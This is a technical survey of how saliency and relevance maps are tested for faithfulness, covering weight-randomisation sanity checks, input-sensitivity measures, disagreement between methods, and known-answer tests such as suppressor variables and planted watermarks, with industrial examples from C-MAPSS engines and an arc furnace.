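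Hooker and colleagues' results on photographs suggest that this comparison could be close. They also ran ROAR in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and discarding the rest, much as Agarwal and colleagues did with variables. When they kept only 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph, accuracy was 63.60% with randomly chosen pixels and 63.25% with pixels chosen by SmoothGrad-Squared, which had been among the best methods in the removal test. Good accuracy after discarding the low-ranked inputs is therefore weak evidence that a map is better than a random one.

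Other changes could also explain the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues chose new layer sizes in each round, so the final detector differs from the first in its layer sizes as well as its inputs. Their procedure also uses relevance calculated on the test data to decide which variables to discard, which could make the reported test accuracy too optimistic.

They also plotted the variables that LRP ranked highest for two of the faults and confirmed that these moved away from their normal values when the fault occurred. This makes the maps plausible to a process engineer. The researchers could have tested whether the original network relied on those variables by freezing each one at its normal value and running that network again.

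## Randomised models, noisy inputs and repeated training

Deletion tests change a model's inputs. Engineers can also test a relevance map by changing the model itself, or by changing an input very slightly. The map describes one particular model, so it should change when the model does. It should stay much the same when a temperature reading drifts by less than the sensor's error. Either test alone is easy to pass. A heatmap that always highlights the centre of the photograph stays the same when the input changes slightly, and a heatmap of fresh random noise differs from one model to the next.

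### Replacing learned weights with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a randomisation test. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroys what the network learned, and compares the relevance maps from before and after. If the maps look alike, the method that produced them can't help anyone find faults in the model, because it gives a similar map for a network that has learned nothing.

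The researchers randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts with the layer next to the output and works towards the input, one layer at a time, until no learned weights remain. Independent randomisation replaces the weights of a single layer and leaves the rest as trained, to show which layers a map depends on. Cascading randomisation took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The researchers also tested small networks that classified handwritten digits and clothing images, and a much larger one that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays.

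In a related test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Its maps can't be showing how the images relate to the labels if they resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors.

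The result depends on how one measures the similarity between two maps. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

- the rank correlation of the scores, with their signs
- the rank correlation of their absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of the scores in small windows
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions

To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

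The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. It failed the test. For one X-ray, its maps of the trained network and of the same network with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

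Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that part of this failure came from a bug in the original code, which had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers changed. With the bug fixed, the maps still do not change when the last layer is randomised, so the method fails, but less completely than the first paper reported.

Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results on Inception v3. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

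An invented image of four pixels, two black (value 0) and two white (value 1), shows how this can happen. If the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2, multiplying by the input gives 0, 0, 3 and −2. With random weights, the gradients might be −1, 2, −2 and 3, giving 0, 0, −2 and 3. The signed maps have a rank correlation of −1 because they rank the pixels in opposite orders. The absolute values have a rank correlation of 0.78, because the black pixels score 0 whatever the weights are. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score would therefore display the white shape in both cases. The same could happen with any part photographed against a black background.

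Convolutional networks can also produce plausible maps without training. Adebayo and colleagues show that even one layer of random filters produces maps that trace edges, because the set of active neurons changes at an edge but not across a uniform area. An untrained network might therefore produce a convincing heatmap of a scratch.

### Why some propagation rules ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that the same failure was common among methods that alter the backward pass, including several versions of LRP. It is serious in a classifier's map because the last layers determine which class the network chooses.

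Their explanation uses matrices. A method that works backwards multiplies the relevance scores by one matrix for each layer. If *v* is the relevance at the output and *Z*₁ is the matrix nearest the input, then

map = *Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ × *v*

Under the z⁺ rule, which keeps only positive contributions, no matrix has a negative entry. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which is a column *c* multiplied by a row *g*. The map is then

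*c* × (*g* × *v*)

The part in brackets is a single number, so the relevance that enters at the output affects only the brightness of the picture *c*. Software usually rescales that brightness before display.

A small example shows how fast this happens. Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and that each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron in the same position in the preceding layer and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.504 and 0.496 after three. Starting on the second neuron swaps the two shares. After ten layers, the shares from both starting points match to six decimal places, so an engineer who switched the explained output from "scratch" to "stain" would get the same heatmap.

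Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs. They started the backward pass from random relevance scores and measured the cosine similarity between the results as they approached the input. Apart from the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, almost every altered method reached a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the results are identical except for scale. For one photograph, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

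DeepLIFT measures each neuron's change from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions mix. When the researchers removed the mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, which is good evidence for their explanation. But a few negative entries are not enough to prevent convergence, since a common version of LRP that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones still converged.

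Engineers often combine rules, using the basic LRP rule for the final layers and a rule that gives more weight to positive contributions for the convolutional layers. When this combination was tested on one network, randomising the weights changed the map, but mainly by brightening some areas and dimming others. The class can then affect roughly where a red patch appears, but not its fine detail. The chemical plant study by Agarwal and colleagues used the epsilon rule, which is close to the basic rule, so this problem should not affect its relevance scores.

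*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably. It argues that they represent the input information the network used, not scores for the inputs, and notes that such methods have helped researchers detect spurious correlations. Even if this interpretation is right, an inspector who reads the colours as degrees of importance would misread the map.

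### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can fail the randomisation test because of the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a correct map of a random network may do the same, so similar maps do not show whether the method is faithful.

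Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the maps of a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient over Guided Backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods.

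This does not show that Guided Backpropagation depends on later layers. Yona and Greenfeld designed their tasks so that the early layers of a trained network would differ from those of an untrained one, and Guided Backpropagation depends on early layers. Maps for an inspection model that distinguishes several types of defect must also depend on the last layer.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that randomisation and deletion tests can rank explanation methods differently. Guided Backpropagation does worse than the gradient and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test. But when the researchers blurred the top-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than those two methods.

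They attribute the conflict partly to noise. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero when the maps are unrelated noise, so a meaningless map gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage. The effect can be large. If a map stays the same whatever the weights, but each calculation adds fresh random noise with the same variance as the map, the correlation between two versions falls from 1 to 0.5, and the method appears to respond to the model.

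The other part of their explanation is that cascading randomisation leaves much of the network unchanged. The early layers keep their learned weights, so a pixel they don't respond to can't affect the output through any later layer. Strong activations also tend to stay important. By one of their theorems, if one of two equal-sized groups of activations is ten times as strong as the other and contributes positively to a neuron in a random layer, the weaker group will contribute more only about 3% of the time.

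Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly related to the original scores, so a faithful map should hardly change. They therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, and not to rank methods that pass.

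### Revised tests and the meaning of a pass

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with a "smooth" version, which removes some of the noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it with another. Gradient methods then did worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. However, the largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

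Their "efficient" version replaces the similarity measure with a measure of disorder. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the scores in bin *i*. If *H*₀ is the entropy for the trained network and *H*₁ is the entropy after complete randomisation, the result is (*H*₁ − *H*₀)/*H*₀, and a higher value is better. For example, a map with 90% of its scores in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.325. If the scores spread evenly over four bins after randomisation, the entropy rises to 1.386 and the result is 3.26.

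This avoids the problem with SSIM but ignores position. If a heatmap moved from one corner of the photograph to the opposite corner, its entropy would stay the same, so the efficient test would record no change.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods with a map of random scores. The ranking depended heavily on the version of the test, and the efficient version placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods. In some settings, the random map scored slightly better than LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. They also scored each version's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results held under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. Depending on the setting, the original version scored 0.52 to 0.69 and the efficient version 0.55 to 0.74.

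They conclude that all ten methods pass the basic yes-or-no test, since every map changed at least slightly. A pass therefore shows only that a map depends in some way on the model's weights. The Grad-CAM maps in the wafer study, which showed almost the same blob for every defect, would probably pass too, because a network with different weights would place the blob elsewhere. A failure is more informative, if the engineer kept the signs of the scores and confirmed that the model's output changed.

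A quicker check for an inspection model with several defect types is to compare the maps for two types on the same photograph. When Sixt and colleagues did this with ImageNet classes, the two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The check works less well for a model that only separates good parts from defective ones, because evidence for one answer is evidence against the other, so a correct map may highlight the same place for both.

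### Small changes to the input

To test the other requirement, an engineer changes the input slightly and measures how far the map moves. Yeh and colleagues, who proposed the infidelity measure, also define the sensitivity of a map as the largest change that any small disturbance δ can cause:

Sensitivity = max ‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ(*x*)‖, for ‖δ‖ ≤ *r*

Here φ(*x*) is the map for input *x*, and *r* is the largest disturbance allowed. For sensors, a sensible choice of *r* is the measurement error in the manufacturer's specification.

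Low sensitivity is not always a good sign, because a faithful map can change sharply when the input changes slightly. In the earlier example of two redundant sensors, with an alarm score of min(1, *p* + *t*), the gradient map is 1 and 1 when both sensors read 0.495 and 0 and 0 when both read 0.505. This jump is correct because the model stops responding to small changes once the total passes the cap. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 does not misrepresent the model either, but it gives each sensor 0.495 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so its steadier map would be easier for an operator to use.

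### Engine life on C-MAPSS

In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to models that predict an engine's remaining useful life (RUL), the number of operating cycles left before failure. They used C-MAPSS, a public NASA data set of simulated jet engines run until they fail. Its simplest part, FD001, has one operating condition and one type of fault, in the high-pressure compressor.

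The researchers trained three kinds of small network: a convolutional network, an LSTM (which processes a series one step at a time and stores information from earlier ones) and a transformer. Each network received the last 30 cycles of sensor readings and predicted a remaining life of up to 125 cycles. On FD001, the LSTM had a typical error of 15.5 cycles, the transformer 16.1 and the convolutional network 18.7. Published convolutional networks often have errors of 12 to 16 cycles, but the researchers say they didn't aim for the best accuracy.

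A relevance map for these networks has one cell for each sensor at each cycle. Nguyen and colleagues made maps with Integrated Gradients and occlusion for the LSTM, and with attention weights from the last layer for the transformer. They then tested the maps on 40 engines:

- **Deletion:** They set the top-ranked 20% of cells to zero and measured how far the predicted life moved. Larger is better.
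- **Insertion:** They started with every cell at zero, restored the top 20%, and measured how far the prediction still was from the original. Smaller is better.
- **Noise:** They added random noise equal to 5% of each sensor's normal spread and calculated the rank correlation between the old map and the new one.
- **Training runs:** They trained a second LSTM from a different random seed and compared its maps with those of the first.

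| Method | Network | Deletion (cycles) | Insertion (cycles) | Agreement under noise | Agreement between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.981 | 0.634 |
| Occlusion | LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.980 | 0.559 |
| Attention | Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.982 | Not tested |

Blanking out the top 20% of cells ranked by Integrated Gradients or occlusion moved the prediction by more than twice the LSTM's typical error, so these cells clearly matter to the prediction. The test didn't include a random ranking, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 36-cycle shift would have come from blanking out a random 20% of cells.

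The low score for attention is harder to interpret because the attention maps come from a different network. The LSTM and the transformer had similar average errors on FD001, but the LSTM totalled 436 and the transformer 807 on the official C-MAPSS score, which penalises late predictions more heavily than early ones. The networks therefore make different mistakes and may also respond differently to missing readings. Running Integrated Gradients on the transformer would have separated the effect of the method from that of the network.

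The deletion test also put attention at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave every sensor the same attention score at a given cycle. Removing 20% of the cells therefore blanks out about six whole cycles and leaves every sensor's other readings in place, while the other methods could remove an informative sensor across the whole window. Nguyen and colleagues are right to conclude that attention weights should not be used to single out a sensor, but this follows from how they built the map, regardless of the deletion test's result.

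The noise test didn't separate the methods, because all three maps barely changed, including the attention map, which did worst on deletion and insertion. The test is still worth running, since a map that failed it would be useless to a maintenance engineer, but a correlation of 0.98 is very little evidence of faithfulness. The researchers also acknowledge that the 5% noise level is a convention and doesn't come from a sensor's data sheet.

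The researchers repeated the deletion test on two harder parts of C-MAPSS, FD002 and FD004, which have six operating conditions, using one LSTM and 20 engines for each. Deleting readings according to Occlusion's map moved the prediction by 61 cycles on FD002 and 52 on FD004, compared with 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients had been slightly ahead on FD001, although the paper says that the ranking of methods did not reverse. Occlusion's lead may also be partly due to the test, because Occlusion and the test both replace readings with zero. After scaling, zero is a sensor's average reading. If the researchers scaled the six conditions together, that average could be a value that no condition produces.

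Nguyen and colleagues recommend that any such heatmap come with the model's accuracy, a deletion curve and the agreement between training runs. They write that if removing 20% of the cells hardly changes the prediction, the heatmap should not be treated as a diagnosis. They also state that the study does not certify any model for use on an aircraft.

### What moderate agreement between training runs means

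The correlations of 0.63 and 0.56 come from a single pair of LSTMs, so another pair might agree more or less. The maps may differ because they are unreliable or because the two networks rely on different sensors.

Redundant sensors make the second cause plausible. If *p* and *t* are always equal in the training data, one training run might produce a model that uses only *p* and another a model that uses only *t*. The two models make identical predictions on all the data, but the correct map assigns 1 to *p* and 0 to *t* for the first model, and the reverse for the second. Many of an engine's sensors respond to the same wear, so two LSTMs could easily differ in this way.

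*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports the same effect across 24 data sets, where models with the same predictions could have substantially different relevance scores. Models of the same kind, such as two tree-based models, agreed strongly with each other, while models of different kinds agreed less. The choice between a tree-based model and a neural network can therefore determine which sensor an alarm is attributed to, even if both models raise identical alarms.

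When two training runs produce networks with different relevance maps, an engineer can test both maps on each network. If each network's prediction changes more when the cells ranked highest by its own map are deleted than when those ranked highest by the other map are deleted, the maps reflect a real difference between the networks. If both maps work equally well on both networks, they probably differ because of noise or because several rankings are equally good. In either case, a map made before retraining is weak evidence about the retrained model.

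### Disagreement about a single prediction

Different methods can also disagree about the same model and the same input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, all of whom regularly used such methods at technology and finance companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and twenty-one had often found that the methods disagreed.

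The data scientists rarely compared the scores themselves, because 24 of them considered scores from different methods incomparable. They looked at which inputs came out on top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the share of inputs that two top-*k* lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both:

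Feature agreement = (inputs in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

Rank agreement = (inputs in the same position in both lists) / *k*

For example, if one method ranks temperature, vibration and pressure highest, in that order, and another ranks vibration, temperature and pressure, the feature agreement is 1 and the rank agreement is 1/3.

The methods often disagreed by these measures on four real data sets. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Neither the comparison nor the online study involved factories or aircraft, but nothing suggests that engineers in those industries have a better rule.

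*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME in credit scoring. For one model, the two methods shared 80% of their top ten inputs, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.43. LIME's most important input ranked eleventh in SHAP. An operator who sees only the top few causes of an alarm could therefore see quite different causes depending on which of these standard methods is used.

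Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to choices about how to treat interacting inputs and correlated inputs, and proposes dividing the data into regions where these choices matter less. This works for the two redundant sensors. As long as their readings total less than 1, the alarm score is *p* + *t*, and occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give *p* to the first sensor and *t* to the second. They disagree only above the cap, where the sensors become redundant. Sarpong and Commey similarly attribute many apparent failures to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for, so deciding on the question first should remove much of the disagreement.

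*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make the models simpler and easier to explain. But developers who train for agreement can no longer treat it as independent evidence that the maps are right.

### Averaging maps

Another response to disagreement is to average the maps. *MESD* (2026) rescales the scores from each method and combines them with weights that add up to 1:

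φ = Σ *wₑ* φ⁽ᵉ⁾

where φ⁽ᵉ⁾ is the map from method *e* and *wₑ* is its weight. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) combines rankings instead.

Averaging helps when the maps are noisy estimates of the same quantity. KernelSHAP, for instance, samples different sets of inputs each time it runs, and the average of four independent runs has half the random error of one. Averaging also helps when the plant uses the average prediction of several networks. For Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, the average of the networks' maps equals the map of the averaged prediction if all the maps use the same reference. A team worried about the moderate agreement between training runs could therefore use the averaged prediction of several LSTMs in the plant and explain that prediction.

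Averaging different methods is harder to justify. When both redundant sensors read 1, occlusion scores each by the drop in output when it alone fails, which is 0, while Integrated Gradients scores each by its share of the total, which is 0.5. The average, 0.25, measures neither. Averaged maps also tend to be smoother, and Song and colleagues found that blurring a map usually improves its score on tests such as ROAR, so averaging may improve the score without making the map more faithful.

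Relevance maps can be altered without changing a model's predictions. *MESD* cites earlier work in which combining explanations made them more consistent and less vulnerable to such manipulation. But averaging can't correct an error that all the methods share. Integrated Gradients with a black reference, occlusion with black, and the gradient multiplied by the input all give the perfectly black crack a score of zero, so averaging them would not reveal it.

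## Tests where the right answer is known

Engineers can catch an error that several methods share only if they know in advance what the map should highlight. In a known-answer test, they either generate data in which only certain inputs carry information about the fault, or train a model that has to rely on a feature they have planted. Such tests can also avoid the problem of fill values. For example, *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) plants the causes in artificial time series and scores each map against them without altering any input.

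*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the truth about the process that generated the data from the truth about the model's behaviour. Suppose an engineer simulates a plant in which only vibration signals the fault, but the map highlights temperature. The map may be wrong, or the model may really use temperature because of a coincidence in the training data. Generated data therefore test the model and the map together, so a good result is evidence for both, but a bad one doesn't show which is at fault. If the engineer has instead proved that the model relies on a planted feature, a map that misses the feature must be wrong.

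The surest way to know what a model uses is to write it by hand, as we did with the two-sensor alarm in the earlier sections. *AttributionLab* (2023) also uses a fully synthetic setting. It acknowledges that this setting may seem primitive compared with real networks, but recommends it for testing methods before deployment.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues find the right answer experimentally, by building artificial inputs from separate parts, removing one part at a time and recording how far the model's output falls. Because the inputs are artificial, removing a part need not leave a damaged picture. They applied this to images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine widely used methods they tested. But they calculate the right answer in the same way as occlusion. For the two redundant sensors, the right answer would be 0 for each, so Shapley values of 0.5 would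 count as wrong.

Even in simple cases, the part of the data that distinguishes the classes can differ from the part the model uses. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position in 150 steps of noise. The pattern was twice as strong, or twice as long, in one class as in the other. They scored maps from three methods by how well they located the pattern, and separately with a form of deletion test. The two scores were only weakly correlated and often differed on which class had the better maps.

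In seven of the eight data sets, the maps located the pattern better in the class where it was stronger or longer. One possible reason is that the network detects only the stronger pattern and otherwise chooses the other class by default. In that case, a faithful map need not highlight the weaker pattern. To try this on their own networks, engineers can generate similar data with *xaitimesynth*, a software package that Baer released in 2026.

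### A simulated steel furnace

The most detailed industrial test of this kind concerns an electric arc furnace, which melts metal. In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) converted an existing chemical simulation of such a furnace into software that can calculate derivatives. The simulation divides the furnace into five zones (gas, solid metal, liquid metal, solid slag and liquid slag), each with a uniform temperature and composition.

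The researchers varied the oxygen lance rate, the post-combustion oxygen, the arc power, and the rates at which carbon, ferromanganese and solids entered the furnace. They also recorded the temperatures of the liquid metal and slag, and how much silicon dioxide and iron oxide the slag contained. The models had to predict the carbon content of the tapped steel. About a week of simulation produced roughly 10,000 tappings. For each tapping, the simulator also calculated how sensitive the carbon content was to each input, and these sensitivities served as the right answer for the maps.

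They trained three kinds of model: linear regression, a group of four small neural networks, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They added random noise to the training inputs in proportion to each input's range, at levels from 0 to just under 1, and scored the maps on clean data. They repeated this 50 times, each time holding back a different 10% of the data. They also ran the whole procedure on a simple polynomial with two inputs.

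| Method | How the study calculated it | Match with the true sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the model at one data point | Depended strongly on the model; one gradient was often not enough |
| Smoothed gradient | Average gradient over ten similar data points | Good |
| Accumulated local effects | Changes in output over small steps of one input, added up among similar data points | Good |
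| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted nearby | Poor |
| SHAP | Each input's share of the output | Poor |

On the polynomial, LIME and SHAP did poorly even without noise. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours methods that estimate sensitivity. It multiplies each score by the input's value, rescales the scores for each data point to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts the average squared error from 1:

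*s* = 1 − average of (map score − true score)²

An example shows how large the disadvantage can be. Suppose the true output is 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* and the model reproduces it perfectly. The inputs *a*, *b* and *c* average 10, 5 and 5, and today they are 10, 6 and 9. Multiplying the true sensitivities of 3, 2 and 1 by today's inputs gives 30, 12 and 9, which rescale to 1, 0.14 and 0. The SHAP values are 0, 2 and 4. The first is 0 because *a* is at its average, so it contributes nothing to the difference between today's output and the average output. Multiplying the SHAP values by the inputs gives 0, 12 and 36, which rescale to 0, 0.33 and 1. The result is *s* = 0.32, although the model and the SHAP values are both exactly right.

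The study is therefore good evidence against using SHAP to decide which furnace setting to adjust, but much weaker evidence that SHAP incorrectly explains why one tapping differed from the average.

Using random data, the researchers found that a worthless map scores about 0.55, but they measured this on the polynomial, which has only two inputs. Rescaling two scores always turns them into 0 and 1, so each data point counts as entirely right or entirely wrong, and guessing gives about 0.5. With six inputs and evenly spread but unrelated scores, the same formula gives about 0.72. A furnace result of 0.7 would therefore be no better than chance, even though it is well above the reported baseline.

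As noise increased, the models' predictions became less accurate, and so did the sensitivities from the gradient-based methods and accumulated local effects. Linear regression on the polynomial shows why the two are linked. The gradient of a linear model is its coefficients, so the map describes the model perfectly, but it still scored badly because the model had missed most of the relationships in the data.

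However, accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate sensitivities. The output of a tree-based model such as LightGBM changes in steps, so its slope at a single point can be zero or very steep even where its predictions are accurate. On the furnace data, LightGBM's sensitivities improved when the researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, which they suggest had a smoothing effect. An engineer using a tree-based model to choose furnace settings should check its sensitivities separately, against a simulator or small trials on the plant.

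### A sensor that cancels noise

A correct map of a correct model can also fail a test based on the data. Suppose one sensor sits on a bearing and another on the floor nearby. A faulty bearing adds 1 to the bearing sensor's reading. A press in the same hall runs half the time, regardless of the bearing's condition, and adds 1 to both readings while it runs. The model subtracts the floor reading from the bearing reading.

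| Bearing | Press | Bearing sensor | Floor sensor | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy | On | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty | Off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty | On | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The model is always right. If the four cases are equally common, the bearing sensor alone would allow at most 75% accuracy, because a reading of 1 could mean either a fault or a running press. The floor sensor alone would allow only 50%, the same as guessing. Like the room thermometer in the earlier retraining example, the floor sensor is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about the target by itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

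When the bearing is faulty and the press is running, Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 and occlusion with zeros both assign 2 to the bearing sensor and −1 to the floor sensor. These scores are faithful, because disconnecting the floor sensor would raise the output from 1 to 2. But an engineer who knows that the floor sensor can't detect bearing faults may conclude that the model has learned a shortcut. Removing the floor sensor for that reason would cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%.

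Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a version of this problem that Stefan Haufe and others had published in 2014. Both inputs contain random noise with standard deviations *s₁* and *s₂* and correlation *c*, and only the first input contains the signal. The best possible linear model gives the two inputs weights in the ratio

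*w₂*/*w₁* = −*c* × *s₁*/*s₂*

In one of the paper's settings, *c* = 0.8, *s₁*² = 0.8 and *s₂*² = 0.5, which makes the ratio −1.01. The suppressor gets a slightly larger weight, ignoring sign, than the only informative input, so keeping just the top-ranked input would keep the wrong one. Wilming and colleagues proved that the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual forms of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. It also scores as important in deletion tests.

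In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) regard this as a failure of both the maps and the deletion tests. They argue that a method should score an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the target. Otherwise, experts can't use the maps to check a model against what they know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) turned this requirement into a benchmark, and many popular methods did badly on it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) likewise treats scores for suppressors as errors to reduce.

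They are right that experts will misread such maps, but calling the score an error is too strong. Starting the press changes both readings but not the output, while disconnecting the floor sensor does change the output. So whether the floor sensor matters depends on the intervention, as in Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness. A failed floor sensor matters a great deal for safety, as the stuck room thermometer did.

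The requirement of statistical association also excludes inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose a fault occurs when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Neither valve's position alone is associated with the fault, but the two positions together determine it. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative and leave such interactions to future work.

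Some methods, such as the "pattern" method, give the suppressor a score of zero. The pattern method uses the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is 0.25 for the bearing sensor and 0 for the floor sensor. But it would also give a positive score to a third sensor that responds to the fault, even if the model does not use that sensor. The pattern method is therefore useful for finding sensors that vary with the model's output, but occlusion is better for identifying which ones the model depends on.

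An engineer who sees an unexpected sensor highlighted on a map can train a small model on that sensor alone. If this model predicts the fault better than chance, the sensor may be a shortcut or a real sign of the fault. Otherwise, it may be a suppressor or part of a combination. The same applies to photographs, where Haufe and colleagues list lighting as a possible suppressor. A network could use the background to judge the lighting and correct for it, so a highlighted reflection does not always mean the model is bad.

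### Models trained to use a planted feature

To prove that a model uses a particular feature, it is not enough to add the feature to every image of one class. The model may still rely on the original differences between the classes. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid this by making the original differences useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and give each photograph a new label by tossing a coin.
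2. Alter every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others alone.
3. Train a network on the new labels. If it ignores the watermark, its expected accuracy is 50%.
4. Keep the network if its accuracy on new photographs exceeds 95%, since it must then be using the watermark.
5. Measure how much of the map's total score, ignoring signs, falls in the area where the watermark appears or would have appeared.

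The last step includes the empty area in photographs without a watermark because the network may base a negative answer on its absence.

They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks passed the accuracy check. SHAP had the best maps, with 69% of the total score inside the altered area on average. But that area covered an average of 40% of the photograph, so a uniform map would have averaged 40%. None of the five methods came consistently close to 100%. The maps were usually better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence, and SHAP did better with more visible watermarks, which people need the least help to find.

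Zhou and colleagues' target of 100% seems too strict for some of the alterations. To decide whether part of a photograph is unusually bright, a network might compare it with the rest. The surrounding pixels contain no information about the label by themselves, but, like the floor sensor, they can help the network interpret the pixels that do. This objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise without comparing them with their surroundings.

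A similar experiment with beer reviews is evidence against treating attention weights as relevance. The researchers assigned labels at random, changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, and trained a network that reached over 97% accuracy. Only the articles could predict the label, but they received just 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the text.

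Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on a map. Developers first train a model that must use a known feature, then check that their chosen method highlights it.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

A dry run tests for features the developer has thought of, but supporters of relevance maps also hope to find shortcuts nobody suspects. In a well-known success, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP on an image classifier that recognised horses accurately. For some photographs, most of the relevance fell on the lower left corner, where a tag gave the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the public data set had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags before.

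The researchers then confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs weakened the classifier's decision considerably, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These results are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they come from testing the model directly.

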